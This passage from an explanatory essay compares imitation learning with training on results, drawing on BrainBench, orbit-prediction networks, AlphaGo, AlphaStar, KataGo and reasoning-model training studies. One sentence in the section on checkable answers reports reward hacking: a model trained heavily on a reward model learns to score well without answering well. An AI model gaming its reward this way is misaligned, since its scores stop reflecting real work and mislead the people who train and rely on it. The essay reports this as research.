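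Luo and colleagues checked in several ways whether the BrainBench test abstracts had been in the models' training data. One check compared how much an ordinary compression program could shrink a passage with how predictable the model found it. A passage that is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict, such as the Gettysburg Address, has probably been memorized. The BrainBench abstracts showed no such sign, but neither did scientific articles known to be in some models' training data, so a paper that appears only once in the training data may leave no detectable trace. The models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023, which were more likely to have appeared somewhere as preprints. The most convincing check was a small model trained from scratch on published neuroscience papers, excluding preprints and the test abstracts, which also outscored the experts.

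The comparison is with the average expert, which is the easiest of the four standards to interpret but often the easiest to beat. If nine experts who were each right 63.4% of the time voted, and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 80% of the time. Real experts share some errors, so the true figure would be lower, but a panel might have come close to the models. However, models and experts tended to fail on different items. Item difficulty had a correlation of only 0.15 between a model and the experts, compared with 0.75 between two models. The models were therefore using something in the abstracts that the experts were not.

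The models' success on BrainBench may not come from knowledge of the brain. Scientists write an abstract after they know the result, and they choose the background sentences to lead up to it. A model trained on a great many abstracts could pick up on this framing better than a person can. The models did much worse when they were given only the sentences that differed between the two versions of an abstract, and also when the surrounding sentences came from other studies in the same subfield. These results show that the models used the details of each study, which include its framing. BrainBench also treats the published result as correct, even if the finding later fails to replicate. Testing models on study plans written before the experiments would remove the clues in the framing.

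A follow-up, *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), reports that models trained on text in reverse order also excel at BrainBench. A perfect predictor would rank the two abstracts identically in either direction, because the probability of a whole passage is the same whether it is computed word by word from the first word or from the last. The result still shows that a model can beat experts at this task without reading as people do.

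Two later studies tested prediction more directly and reached different conclusions. *SciPredict* (2026) tests models on the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the test-taker reads about two research ideas and picks the one that worked better. The table compares both studies with BrainBench.

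| What the test-taker predicts | Training of the models | Models right | Experts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real result of a neuroscience study, from two versions | Imitation, with or without chat training | 81.4% | 63.4% |
| The outcome of an experiment in the natural sciences | Imitation and later training | 14% to 26% | about 20% |
| Which of two AI research ideas worked better | GPT-4.1, trained further on 6,000 past comparisons | 64.4% | 48.9% |

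Scores around 20% mean that most of the questions in the middle row can't be choices between two options. Some models did better than the experts there, but the more important finding is that the models' confidence didn't track their accuracy. The experts were right on about 5% of the outcomes they thought nobody could predict without doing the experiment, and on about 80% of those they thought most predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time however confident they were. On BrainBench, the models' confidence did track their accuracy. The difference may come from how the researchers measured confidence. Luo and colleagues read it from the probabilities inside the model, and they warn that asking a model in words can give less reliable judgments.

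In the study of AI research, each expert answer pooled the judgment of five specialists who together spent more than 45 minutes on it. The system beat the experts by seven correct answers, but on only 45 pairs. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended, it was right 77% of the time. Leading models without the further training did no better than chance. That training used the measured results of past experiments, so the system learned from those results as well as from what researchers had said about them.

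### Orbits without a law of gravity

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a reader of Brahe's journal and assume that better prediction of the planets would push a model toward the laws behind their movement. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* with a network about the size of GPT-2. They trained it only to predict the next token on 10 million simulated solar systems, using the planets' positions at regular intervals in place of words. The data contained no human opinions, because a computer had generated every orbit from Newton's laws.

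The network predicted the orbits of planets in new solar systems almost perfectly. To test whether it had learned why planets move as they do, the researchers gave it a little more training, this time on the force between a planet and its sun. Newton's law makes that force proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that had learned the law should need only a few examples to predict the force correctly everywhere else, but this one predicted it badly.

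Vafa and colleagues then repeated the test with 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. They applied it to five samples of the network's predictions and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One left out distance and used only the cosine of a cosine of one of the masses. When they gave a comparison system the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found Newton's law every time.

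A second experiment, on the board game Othello, suggests why. Networks trained to predict moves almost always chose legal ones. After further training to reconstruct the board, they often got the board wrong while still getting the list of legal moves right. They had learned little more about the board than they needed to predict the next move. The orbit network may have done the same, because someone with enough past positions of a planet can extend its path without thinking about force.

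Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the failure on how positions were turned into tokens by Vafa and colleagues, who divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The tokens did not indicate which bins were close together, so the network had to learn this during training. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned it only roughly, so it could not calculate the distances it needed to work out gravity.

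They trained new networks on plain numbers instead of tokens, adding random noise to the inputs so that the networks learned to recover from small errors. They then varied how many past positions each network could use, and tested how accurately a simple formula could read certain quantities from the network's internal state, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Past positions the network sees | Force on the planet | Shape of its elliptical orbit |
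|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Networks given many past positions fitted an ellipse to them, as Kepler did, while those given only two had to work out the force, as Newton did. The networks given more positions also predicted more accurately, so training them only to predict better would not have moved them from Kepler's account to Newton's.

The reply only partly answers the original study. Liu and colleagues showed that information about force is present in the network, whereas Vafa and colleagues had tested whether a network uses such information on a new task. The orbits were also simpler, because every planet orbited a sun with the same pull. Still, the result fits the Brahe example reasonably well, since Brahe never found the ellipses and a network that predicted positions found something close to them. The network found the simplest regularity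 that made its predictions good, and it got as far as Newton only with a restriction that the researchers chose because they already knew the physics. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the original study, now proposes judging such systems on the simplicity and scope of their theories as well as on prediction.

### Models that know nothing after a certain date

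Researchers can also test a model on what people found out after a chosen date, but the model has to be trained only on text from before that date. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that telling a modern model to ignore later knowledge does not work reliably, especially when that knowledge bears on the question only indirectly.

Several groups have trained language models only on text from before a cutoff date. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 7.24 billion weights trained on 54 billion tokens of historical text. It also presents a test of 2,344 events, which checks what the model learned and whether later information leaked into its training text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Levine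 and colleagues measured the model's surprise, meaning how improbable it rated the text, on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. Some of that rise must come from new names and words, so surprise is a rough measure of foresight. Levine and colleagues did not compare talkie with people, which could be done using forecasts that people published in 1930.

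They also gave models trained on the old text a few examples of programs in Python, a language that dates from 1991, and asked for new ones. Given 100 tries at each problem, the models solved a small share, and every correct answer was a single-line program or a slight change to an example. In the best case, a model was given a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The share solved rose with model size, but slowly.

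It is difficult to keep later information out of a model trained on old text. Documents may be misdated, and old books may include modern introductions and footnotes. Information about the United Nations and the division of Germany reached talkie, although Levine and colleagues had filtered its training text for anachronisms. An earlier, smaller version had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. The chat version of talkie has an additional problem, because Levine and colleagues used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge its answers during later training. A test of discovery should therefore use the base model, which was trained without a modern judge.

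Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the most ambitious version of such a test in New Delhi in February 2026. Researchers would train a system on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis offered this as a test of artificial general intelligence, not of imitation alone. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) reports that he uses the term for a system with all the cognitive abilities that people have. He expects success to require combining today's language models with planning of the kind AlphaGo used, according to HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026).

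Michael Hla, an independent researcher, made the closest attempt so far by training a model called Machina Mirabilis on data from before 1900. Hla gave the model descriptions of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and of the thought experiment about an elevator that helped Einstein toward general relativity. 张 reports that its output once described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. The model mostly failed, producing sentences that sounded like physics of the period but did not connect the phenomena.

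Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the obstacle is one of principle. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, divides reasoning into deduction, which draws conclusions from rules, induction, which finds rules in many cases, and abduction, which invents an explanation. He argues that language models are good at induction, are quickly mastering deduction, and could plausibly have derived general relativity from Einstein's assumptions, but could not have made those assumptions themselves. The Decoder's summary of the argument, *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, explains that the evidence of the time gave little reason to make them. Newton's theory fitted almost every observation. The known exception was a tiny shift in the orbit of Mercury, about a hundredth of a degree per century. Astronomers had proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to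 account for it, and a system that learns by reducing its errors would have done the same.

This is a strong argument about what prediction rewards, because a discrepancy of a hundredth of a degree per century in Mercury's orbit would barely change a language model's average loss, even if its training data contained every observation of the planet ever made. It is a weaker argument that no language model could find Einstein's explanation, because language models do more than report the explanation that lowers their loss most. If a model can state Einstein's assumptions when asked to list unusual ones, someone can follow them up.

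The 1911 record also contains several parts of general relativity. In 1907 Einstein had the idea that a falling person feels no weight, and in 1911 he published a calculation of how gravity bends light. The mathematics he later needed had been in print since about 1900. A model that put these together would be doing something like the learner in Cunningham's three-weight example, who works out from two people's notes an answer that neither of them had. That would be remarkable, but it would be better evidence that models can pool what people know than that they can invent.

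A date-limited model's failure on Hassabis's test would also be hard to interpret. Most of the relevant physics was published in German and French, and talkie was trained almost entirely on English text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the first ChatGPT. A modern model of that size could not do original physics either, even though its training data includes the physics published since 1911, so for now a failure would mainly show that the model is small.

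### Forecasting events

Questions about the future avoid contamination because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made. The Forecasting Research Institute's test, ForecastBench, puts such questions to language models, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Once the outcome is known, each forecast gets a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and 1 if the event happened, or 0 if it didn't. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

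In October 2025, after adjusting for question difficulty, the institute scored the superforecasters at 0.081 and the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at 0.101. Models were already forecasting better than the public. The superforecasters' score is for the median of their forecasts on each question, which is a much harder standard to beat than the average expert in BrainBench.

GPT-4.5 is a chat model, so it had instruction tuning and preference training on top of next-token prediction. But OpenAI presented it mainly as an advance in scaling up next-token prediction, and it does not reason at length before it answers. Its score is therefore better evidence about imitation than the score of a model trained at length on results. The institute also drew a straight line through the scores of successive models, and the line reached the superforecasters' level in about November 2026, with a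 margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028. The projection alone therefore cannot establish whether models have caught up.

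## What training on results added in Go and StarCraft

When a system has been trained both to imitate people and on results, its final score doesn't show how much each kind of training contributed. DeepMind's programs for Go and the video game StarCraft II are more informative because DeepMind tested them at several stages of training.

### AlphaGo, stage by stage

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the first version of AlphaGo. The team first trained a network to predict human moves, using about 30 million positions from games that strong amateurs, ranked 6 to 9 dan, played on the KGS Go server. On new positions, the network's first choice matched the human's move 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program.

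This network was weaker than the people it copied. Without search, it rated 1,517 on the team's Elo scale, where two commercial programs that had reached 6 dan on KGS rated about 1,900. The scale matches human ranks only approximately, but 400 points is close to two amateur ranks.

The second network started as a copy of the first and was then trained on game results. It played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, and after each game the training procedure made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. Varying the opponent kept the network from learning tricks that worked only against its latest version. After a day of training and about 1.3 million games, it won more than 80% of its games against the imitation network. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, a program of about 2 dan that simulated 100,000 continuations before each move, although the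 network did no search. The best earlier network trained only by imitation had won 11% of its games against Pachi.

The 80% win rate may not be entirely due to new skill. By the Elo formula it is a lead of about 240 points, and KataGo's human-imitating network gained 430 to 750 points just by playing the move it rated most likely instead of sampling. AlphaGo's second network did sample its moves in these tests, but training on results had pushed its probabilities toward a single best move. It would therefore have made fewer random errors than an imitator that sampled, even if it had learned nothing new about Go.

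The team's third network, the value network, estimated who would win from a given position. They first trained it on the outcomes of the human games, and it memorized them. Its average squared error was 0.19 on its training games and 0.37 on new ones. Consecutive positions differ by one stone and share an outcome, so millions of positions gave far fewer independent examples. The team then had the second network play more than 30 million games against itself and used one position from each. The error on new games fell to 0.234, almost the same as on the training games. Self-play helped here by supplying far more games than the human record contained.

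### How the search chose what to examine

During a game, AlphaGo used these networks to look ahead. It built a tree of possible continuations, and from each position s in the tree it followed the move a with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+u(s,a),\qquad u(s,a)\propto\frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}$$

Here P is the probability that a move-predicting network gave the move, N is the number of times the search had already tried it, and Q is the average evaluation of the positions it had led to. When the search reached a new position, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a playout, in which a fast and much cruder imitation network played both sides to the end of the game. The search then updated Q and N for every move on the path to that position. When time ran out, AlphaGo played the move it had tried most often.

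P therefore determines which moves the search tries first, and Q counts for more as evidence builds up. Suppose the network gives the natural move a probability of 60% and another move 2%, and both have the same Q. The search tries the other move after about 30 tries of the natural one. If the other move's probability is 0.01%, the search tries it after about 6,000 tries of the natural move, or fewer if the natural move's Q falls.

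Training on results lets a program play moves that an imitator would almost never choose. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one in March 2016. DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of a person playing the program's most famous move, Move 37 of the second game, at 1 in 10,000. It gives the same odds for Lee's Move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him win, so people can find such moves too.

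The results-trained network was the stronger player, but the search worked better when P came from the imitation network. Silver and colleagues suggested that this was because people choose among a variety of promising moves, while training on results concentrates on one. A search needs good alternatives in case the first move it tries fails. But the value network did better when it learned from the results-trained network's games than from the imitation network's.

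The team also tested versions of AlphaGo with parts removed. All versions in the table ran on one machine and had five seconds per move. Fan Hui, the European champion, was rated 2,908 on the same scale.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Imitation network alone, no search | 1,517 |
| Search with value network and playouts, but a much simpler move predictor | 2,077 |
| Search with imitation network and value network, no playouts | 2,177 |
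| Search with imitation network and playouts, no value network | 2,416 |
| Complete program | 2,890 |

In the version without the value network, every network had learned only from human moves. With search, this version was about 900 points stronger than the imitation network alone and well ahead of every earlier program, but still almost 500 points below Fan. Adding the value network, the only part of the final program that depended on self-play, closed nearly all of that gap. Replacing the main imitation network with a simpler one lowered the program's rating by about 800 points, more than removing the value network did. A larger version running on many machines beat Fan 5–0 in October 2015, though Fan won two of five faster, informal games.

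### AlphaGo Zero's changing teacher

AlphaGo Zero used one network both to suggest moves and to estimate who would win. It started with random weights and played against itself, searching 1,600 continuations before each move. Silver and colleagues then trained the network to reduce the loss

$$l=(z-v)^2-\pi^{\top}\log p+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term compares the network's forecast v with the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The last term keeps the weights θ small. The middle term is the cross-entropy loss from imitation training, except that the network learns to imitate the search instead of a person. Here p is the network's probability for each move, and π is the share of the search spent on each move.

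If the search spent 1,200 of its 1,600 tries on one move and 400 on another, π is 75% and 25%. A network that had given those moves 40% and 60% has a loss of 0.81 on this term, and matching the search would lower it to 0.56. The network learns to choose at once moves it previously found only by looking ahead. The next search starts from better suggestions and is stronger again, so there is always something new to copy, whereas human teachers don't improve in response to the system that copies them.

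After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0.

The same paper reports the most direct comparison with imitation. The team trained a second network of the same design on human games from KGS. It played better at first, but the self-taught program overtook it within 24 hours. The human-trained network remained better at predicting professionals' moves, matching 54.3% of them against 49.0% for the self-taught network after three days. The self-taught network was better at predicting who would win professional games, with an average squared error of 0.177 against 0.207, although it had never learned from a human game. Both programs used search when they played, and the human-trained network had learned from strong amateurs, so the comparison doesn't show how well a copy of the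 best professionals would have done.

A longer run of 40 days, with a larger network, produced the final version. The table gives the ratings of this and earlier versions at five seconds a move.

| Program | Human games in training | Search | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | None | Yes | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | At the start | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | At the start | Yes | 3,739 |
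| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui | At the start | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | None | No | 3,055 |

The Master row matters most for the dispute about a ceiling. Master began by imitating human games, then went through the same kind of self-play training as AlphaGo Zero. In January 2017 it played 60 online games against the strongest professionals and won them all. So starting from human data didn't keep it at human level once it had trained on results and could search. The paper's remark about a ceiling concerned only systems trained to replicate experts.

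AlphaGo Zero beat Master by 89 games to 11. Human games may have steered Master toward a slightly worse style of play, but Master also used playouts and hand-designed board features, so we can't tell from the match how much of the gap came from the human games.

The last row shows how much the network had learned from search. Without looking ahead, it rated higher than Fan Hui and about 1,500 points above the imitation network in the first AlphaGo. Part of that difference comes from better engineering. When the team trained the old and new network designs on the same self-play games, the new design added about 1,200 points to the rating of a program that also used search.

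### StarCraft, where results alone were not enough

Go might suggest that AI doesn't need human data, but StarCraft II is a harder test of that idea. Players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, without seeing most of what the opponent is doing. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues describe AlphaStar, which had to choose from about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and make thousands of choices before it learned whether it had won.

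AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22% of the rankings. The team then trained it on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200, near the top of the rankings. After that, it trained on results for 44 days. At each stage, the team had it play anonymously on the game's official server, with limits on its speed that a professional player had approved.

| Stage of training | Average rating | Share of ranked players below it |
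|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3,699 | 84% |
| After 27 days of training on results | | 99.5% |
| After 44 days of training on results | 6,053 | 99.8% |

AlphaStar's 84% is less impressive than it sounds because everyone it had imitated was in the top 22%. It could outplay only the weaker part of that group, and it was rated about 2,500 points below the players whose wins it had studied last. The opposite happened with the chess program trained on weak players. StarCraft games are long and have an enormous number of possible actions, so errors are more likely to compound than in chess.

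Training on results added about 2,350 rating points but needed human data throughout. In a simplified experiment with one map and one type of army, the team compared ways of using that data. The ratings below are on a separate scale, where a player that never acts scores 0 and the game's "very easy" computer opponent scores 418.

| How the system used human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| Not at all, training on results only | 149 |
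| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation first, then training on results | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for drifting away from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human openings as well | 1,540 |

Training on results from scratch produced a player worse than the easiest opponent built into StarCraft. Imitation followed by training only on results was barely better than imitation alone. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), training tended to abandon strategies that took longer to improve, even good ones, and the human games kept those strategies in use. The result counts against Sutton's claim that starting from human knowledge has always been a mistake in practice, though the experiment was much shorter than the main run and doesn't show that learning from scratch is impossible.

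The final AlphaStar wasn't better than the best people. It placed above 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the server, which leaves about 180 at its level or higher. Dario Wünsch, a professional who advised the team, said its play "doesn't feel superhuman", although its control was excellent. Another professional, Diego Schwimer, thought its strategies were entirely its own, and they made him wonder how much of the game people had explored. AlphaStar had found things that the people it learned from hadn't.

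### How far above people self-play goes

The rating gap in Go is enormous, but a player who is only slightly better on every move can win nearly every game. The AlphaGo Zero team also warned that ratings come out unrealistically high when programs mostly play versions of themselves, so they anchored theirs to the matches against Fan and Lee. A handicap instead measures the gap by how large a head start the weaker player needs for an even game.

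In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo, whose main network learned by self-play. Shin started with two stones on the board, an advantage of about 18 points, or roughly 0.15 points for each move he made. In *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, Son quotes him as saying that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game" and that three stones would have made him the favorite. Some analysts had thought he might need six stones.

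| Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| July 17 | KataGo won by resignation | 245 |
| July 19 | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| July 21 | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

The results listed in IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* suggest that the best human is about two stones behind KataGo under the conditions of the match, which favored Shin. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours a game plus extra time, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't compute during his turns. KataGo also has a setting for handicap games that favors moves a weaker opponent would find hard to answer, but the Go teacher Nate Morse, interviewed in Lantz's *go lives*, said that the organizers had not used it. Without it, KataGo plays as if its opponent were equally strong, so it takes few risks when it is behind.

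Three games are too few for a precise estimate of the gap. Shin told reporters that he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Morse said that FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90% of its casual games against professionals at the same handicap, though the professionals have only a minute for each move. The gap therefore depends a good deal on how much time the human has.

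The gap between programs and people also depends on which people are playing. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* describes how KataGo began a long and complicated corner sequence in the second game, and Shin played more than 50 moves of it without an error. Morse said that Shin had memorized the answers from KataGo's own analysis. The professional Park Jung-sang thought that without ten years of learning from AI, people would have struggled even with a three-stone handicap. If so, self-play took programs further above the players of 2016 than this match suggests, and people have since closed some of the gap by imitating the programs.

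KataGo may not have much room left to improve. Morse thinks a perfect player would beat it by no more than about 14 points, because games between the strongest programs are now so close. Close games are weak evidence, since programs trained in similar ways may make the same mistakes and fail to exploit them in each other's play. But Go has a best possible result, so the game itself limits how far any program can improve, whatever it learned from.

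### Blind spots of a superhuman program

Researchers found a shared mistake of this kind by training a program solely to beat KataGo. *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that the program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It lets KataGo surround a group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the stones KataGo used to do so. KataGo has many chances to save them but doesn't detect the threat until it is too late.

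The attacking program was a poor Go player in general. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it easily. Kellin Pelrine, another researcher and a strong amateur, learned the trick by studying the program's games. *Human games* reports that Pelrine used the trick to win 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, without computer help during play. He also won after giving that program a nine-stone head start.

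Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with KataGo's creator, offers an explanation for why KataGo misjudges groups that loop back on themselves. Such groups are rare in the training games, and a rule of thumb that works for ordinary groups gives the wrong answer for them. A person can usually learn the exception from a few examples, while the network needs many. KataGo exceeds the best person overall but does not match the best person on every question, because an informed amateur was more reliable on these positions.

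Wu has since added many such positions to KataGo's training, and it now evaluates the vast majority of them correctly. Morse said that Shin didn't use the trick, and that the best-known versions would no longer work. But *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that new attackers could beat programs the researchers had retrained to resist the original one. Partly to deal with this problem, AlphaStar's training had included opponents used only to expose its weaknesses. In Go, repeated rounds of training against such opponents stopped the original attack but left the program open to others.

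## Language models that imitate first and then train on results

AlphaStar and the first version of AlphaGo learned to imitate people before they trained on results, and developers build the strongest language models in the same order. In the first stage, next-token prediction produces a base model. In the second, the model writes its own answers to problems, something scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. The score may come from a person's preference, an answer key, software tests or a program that checks proofs.

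The Chinese company DeepSeek described a widely used version of the second stage, called GRPO, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The model writes 16 answers to one problem, and each answer gets a weight

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where r is an answer's score and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the scores spread around their average. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, and the rest score 0. The right answers get a weight of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, and training raises or lowers the probability of each answer's tokens accordingly. If all 16 are wrong, every score equals the average, so the problem teaches the model nothing. GRPO therefore depends on the model producing a right answer now and then, and at the start of training that ability can only come from imitation.

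### Summaries that people preferred to human ones

An early demonstration used people's preferences as the score. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, worked with posts on the discussion site Reddit, where authors often add a short summary of their own post. The OpenAI team first trained language models to imitate those summaries. They then showed hired workers two summaries of the same post, asked which was better, and used the choices to train a second network, called a reward model, to score summaries. If two summaries score r₁ and r₂, the reward model's prediction is that people will prefer the first with probability

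$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}}$$

A lead of one point means 73%. Finally the team trained the summarizer by reinforcement learning to maximize

$$R=r-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}}{\pi_{\text{imitator}}}$$

Each π is the probability that a model gives to the summary, and β sets the size of the penalty for differing from the imitator. A summary that is 100 times as probable under the summarizer as under the imitator has 4.6β subtracted from its reward. The penalty keeps the summarizer's output close to the kind of text that the reward model was trained to score.

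Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred summaries from a model with 1.3 billion weights, further trained on human judgments, to Reddit posters' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate, the figure was 43%. A model with 6.7 billion weights, also trained on human judgments, wrote longer summaries, but after correcting for length, people still preferred them to the posters' about 65% of the time. When people rated summaries from 1 to 7, this model's summaries scored 7 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the human summaries and 20% for those of an imitator of the same size.

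The explanation Cunningham calls tacit knowledge fits this result, since the workers could recognize a better summary than those in the data. But they only compared summaries, so the experiment doesn't show that they couldn't have written a better one themselves. Human-written summaries can also be surprisingly weak. On a collection of news articles, the workers preferred an article's first three sentences to the summary a person had written.

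### What a program can check

A program can compare the final answer to a math problem with the key, or run code against tests. Both checks can miss errors, since a model can reach the right number by bad reasoning and faulty code can pass if the tests don't cover the fault. Checking a whole proof in Lean, a language for writing mathematics, is stricter because a computer verifies that every step follows from the earlier ones. People only have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

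An essay or a piece of advice has no answer key, so developers usually use a reward model. DeepSeek did not use one for reasoning problems because it had found that a model under heavy training learns to score well without answering well. It did use a reward model to make its final chatbot helpful, and trained that reward model on 66,000 pairs of replies judged by another language model rather than by people. DeepSeek applied these preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because using them for longer could lead to the same problem. Silver and Sutton's complaint that prejudged answers impose a ceiling therefore applies much more to open-ended work than to mathematics or code.

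DeepSeek-R1-Zero shows how much training on checkable answers can improve a model. DeepSeek trained it on results directly from a base model, without first having it imitate worked solutions, because the company suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model explored. The training score depended only on whether the final answer was right and in the required format. On the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American high school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, the model's share of right answers rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from many attempts at each problem raised it to 86.7%. Both results are far above the average contestant's, but the best contestants are a harder standard to beat.

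During training, the model's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to go back over its own steps. DeepSeek presented this as reasoning that the model had developed on its own. But the base model had already been trained on a great deal of human mathematics and could solve some of these problems, so training on results may have taught it to reason, or may only have made it more reliable at using what it had learned by imitation. This matters for the question of a ceiling, because if training on results mostly brings out existing abilities, then imitation alone produces systems much more capable than they appear.

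### Given enough tries

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem. They counted a problem as solved if any of k answers was right. For a model with probability p of solving a problem in one try, the chance of solving it in k tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

This can reverse a comparison. Take a made-up test of two problems.

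| | Chance of solving problem A in one try | Chance of solving problem B in one try | Average score, one try | Average score, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After training on results | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model looks far better in one try, but it has lost a problem that the base model could solve.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in open models with between 7 and 32 billion weights, on mathematics, code and problems with pictures. The trained models scored higher with one try per problem, in one case by nearly 30 points on the 2024 AIME, but the base models passed them with tens or hundreds of tries. On one science and mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 tries. In another experiment, training raised the one-try score on the training problems from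 26.1% to 42.5%, but the share solved in 256 tries fell.

A model given many tries can also get an answer right by guessing. In 1,024 tries, a program that picked whole numbers from 0 to 999 at random would have about a 64% chance of hitting a given AIME answer at least once. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. On an easier set of school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On the AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. Guessing is less likely to work for code, since a program has to pass every test, and the result there was the same.

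They concluded that the trained model's reasoning comes from the base model and stays within its limits. The evidence on coverage is fairly strong for the models they tested. They also claimed that every line of reasoning in the trained model already exists in the base model. That claim rests partly on the probability the base model assigned to the trained model's answers, which they measured on only two AIME problems.

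They did widen the range of problems a model could solve by training it to copy solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The trained model beat the base model however many tries they were given. So imitation widened the range where training on results did not, although DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned to reason partly through training on results.

### What the replies found

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), by the developers of some of the models that Yue and colleagues tested, had already concluded that training on results gave a real improvement, not merely a "reranking" of the base model's answers. Later replies tried to show where that improvement lay.

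Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that the usual training recipe spends most of its effort on problems the model can already solve given enough tries. If a model solves a problem in one of eight tries, its chance of solving it in 256 is already close to 100%, so more training on that problem can't raise the 256-try score. It only narrows the model's answers, which can push out solutions to other problems. In their run with a 7-billion-weight model, the share of training spent on problems that the model solved in at least seven of eight tries rose from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the data, the average score on two harder tests rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one try but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256.

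During training, the model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had failed in all eight tries, its 256-try score on the harder tests rose above the base model's. Such training needs a scoring rule that still gives a signal when every answer is wrong, which the rule in the GRPO example above does not. Chen and colleagues' full method, built on the same idea, raised the 256-try score on the 2025 AIME from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. On three larger tests, it matched the base model or beat it by less than half a percentage point.

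A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If its chance of success were 1 in 500 per try, it would fail all 256 tries about 60% of the time. Mazes gave a clearer result. In *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025), a model that handles both images and text solved none of the longer mazes, even in 512 tries. After training on results, it solved about 10% of mazes with two turns, and the maze length it could handle rose from two steps to about six. That looks like a new ability, though far below a person's.

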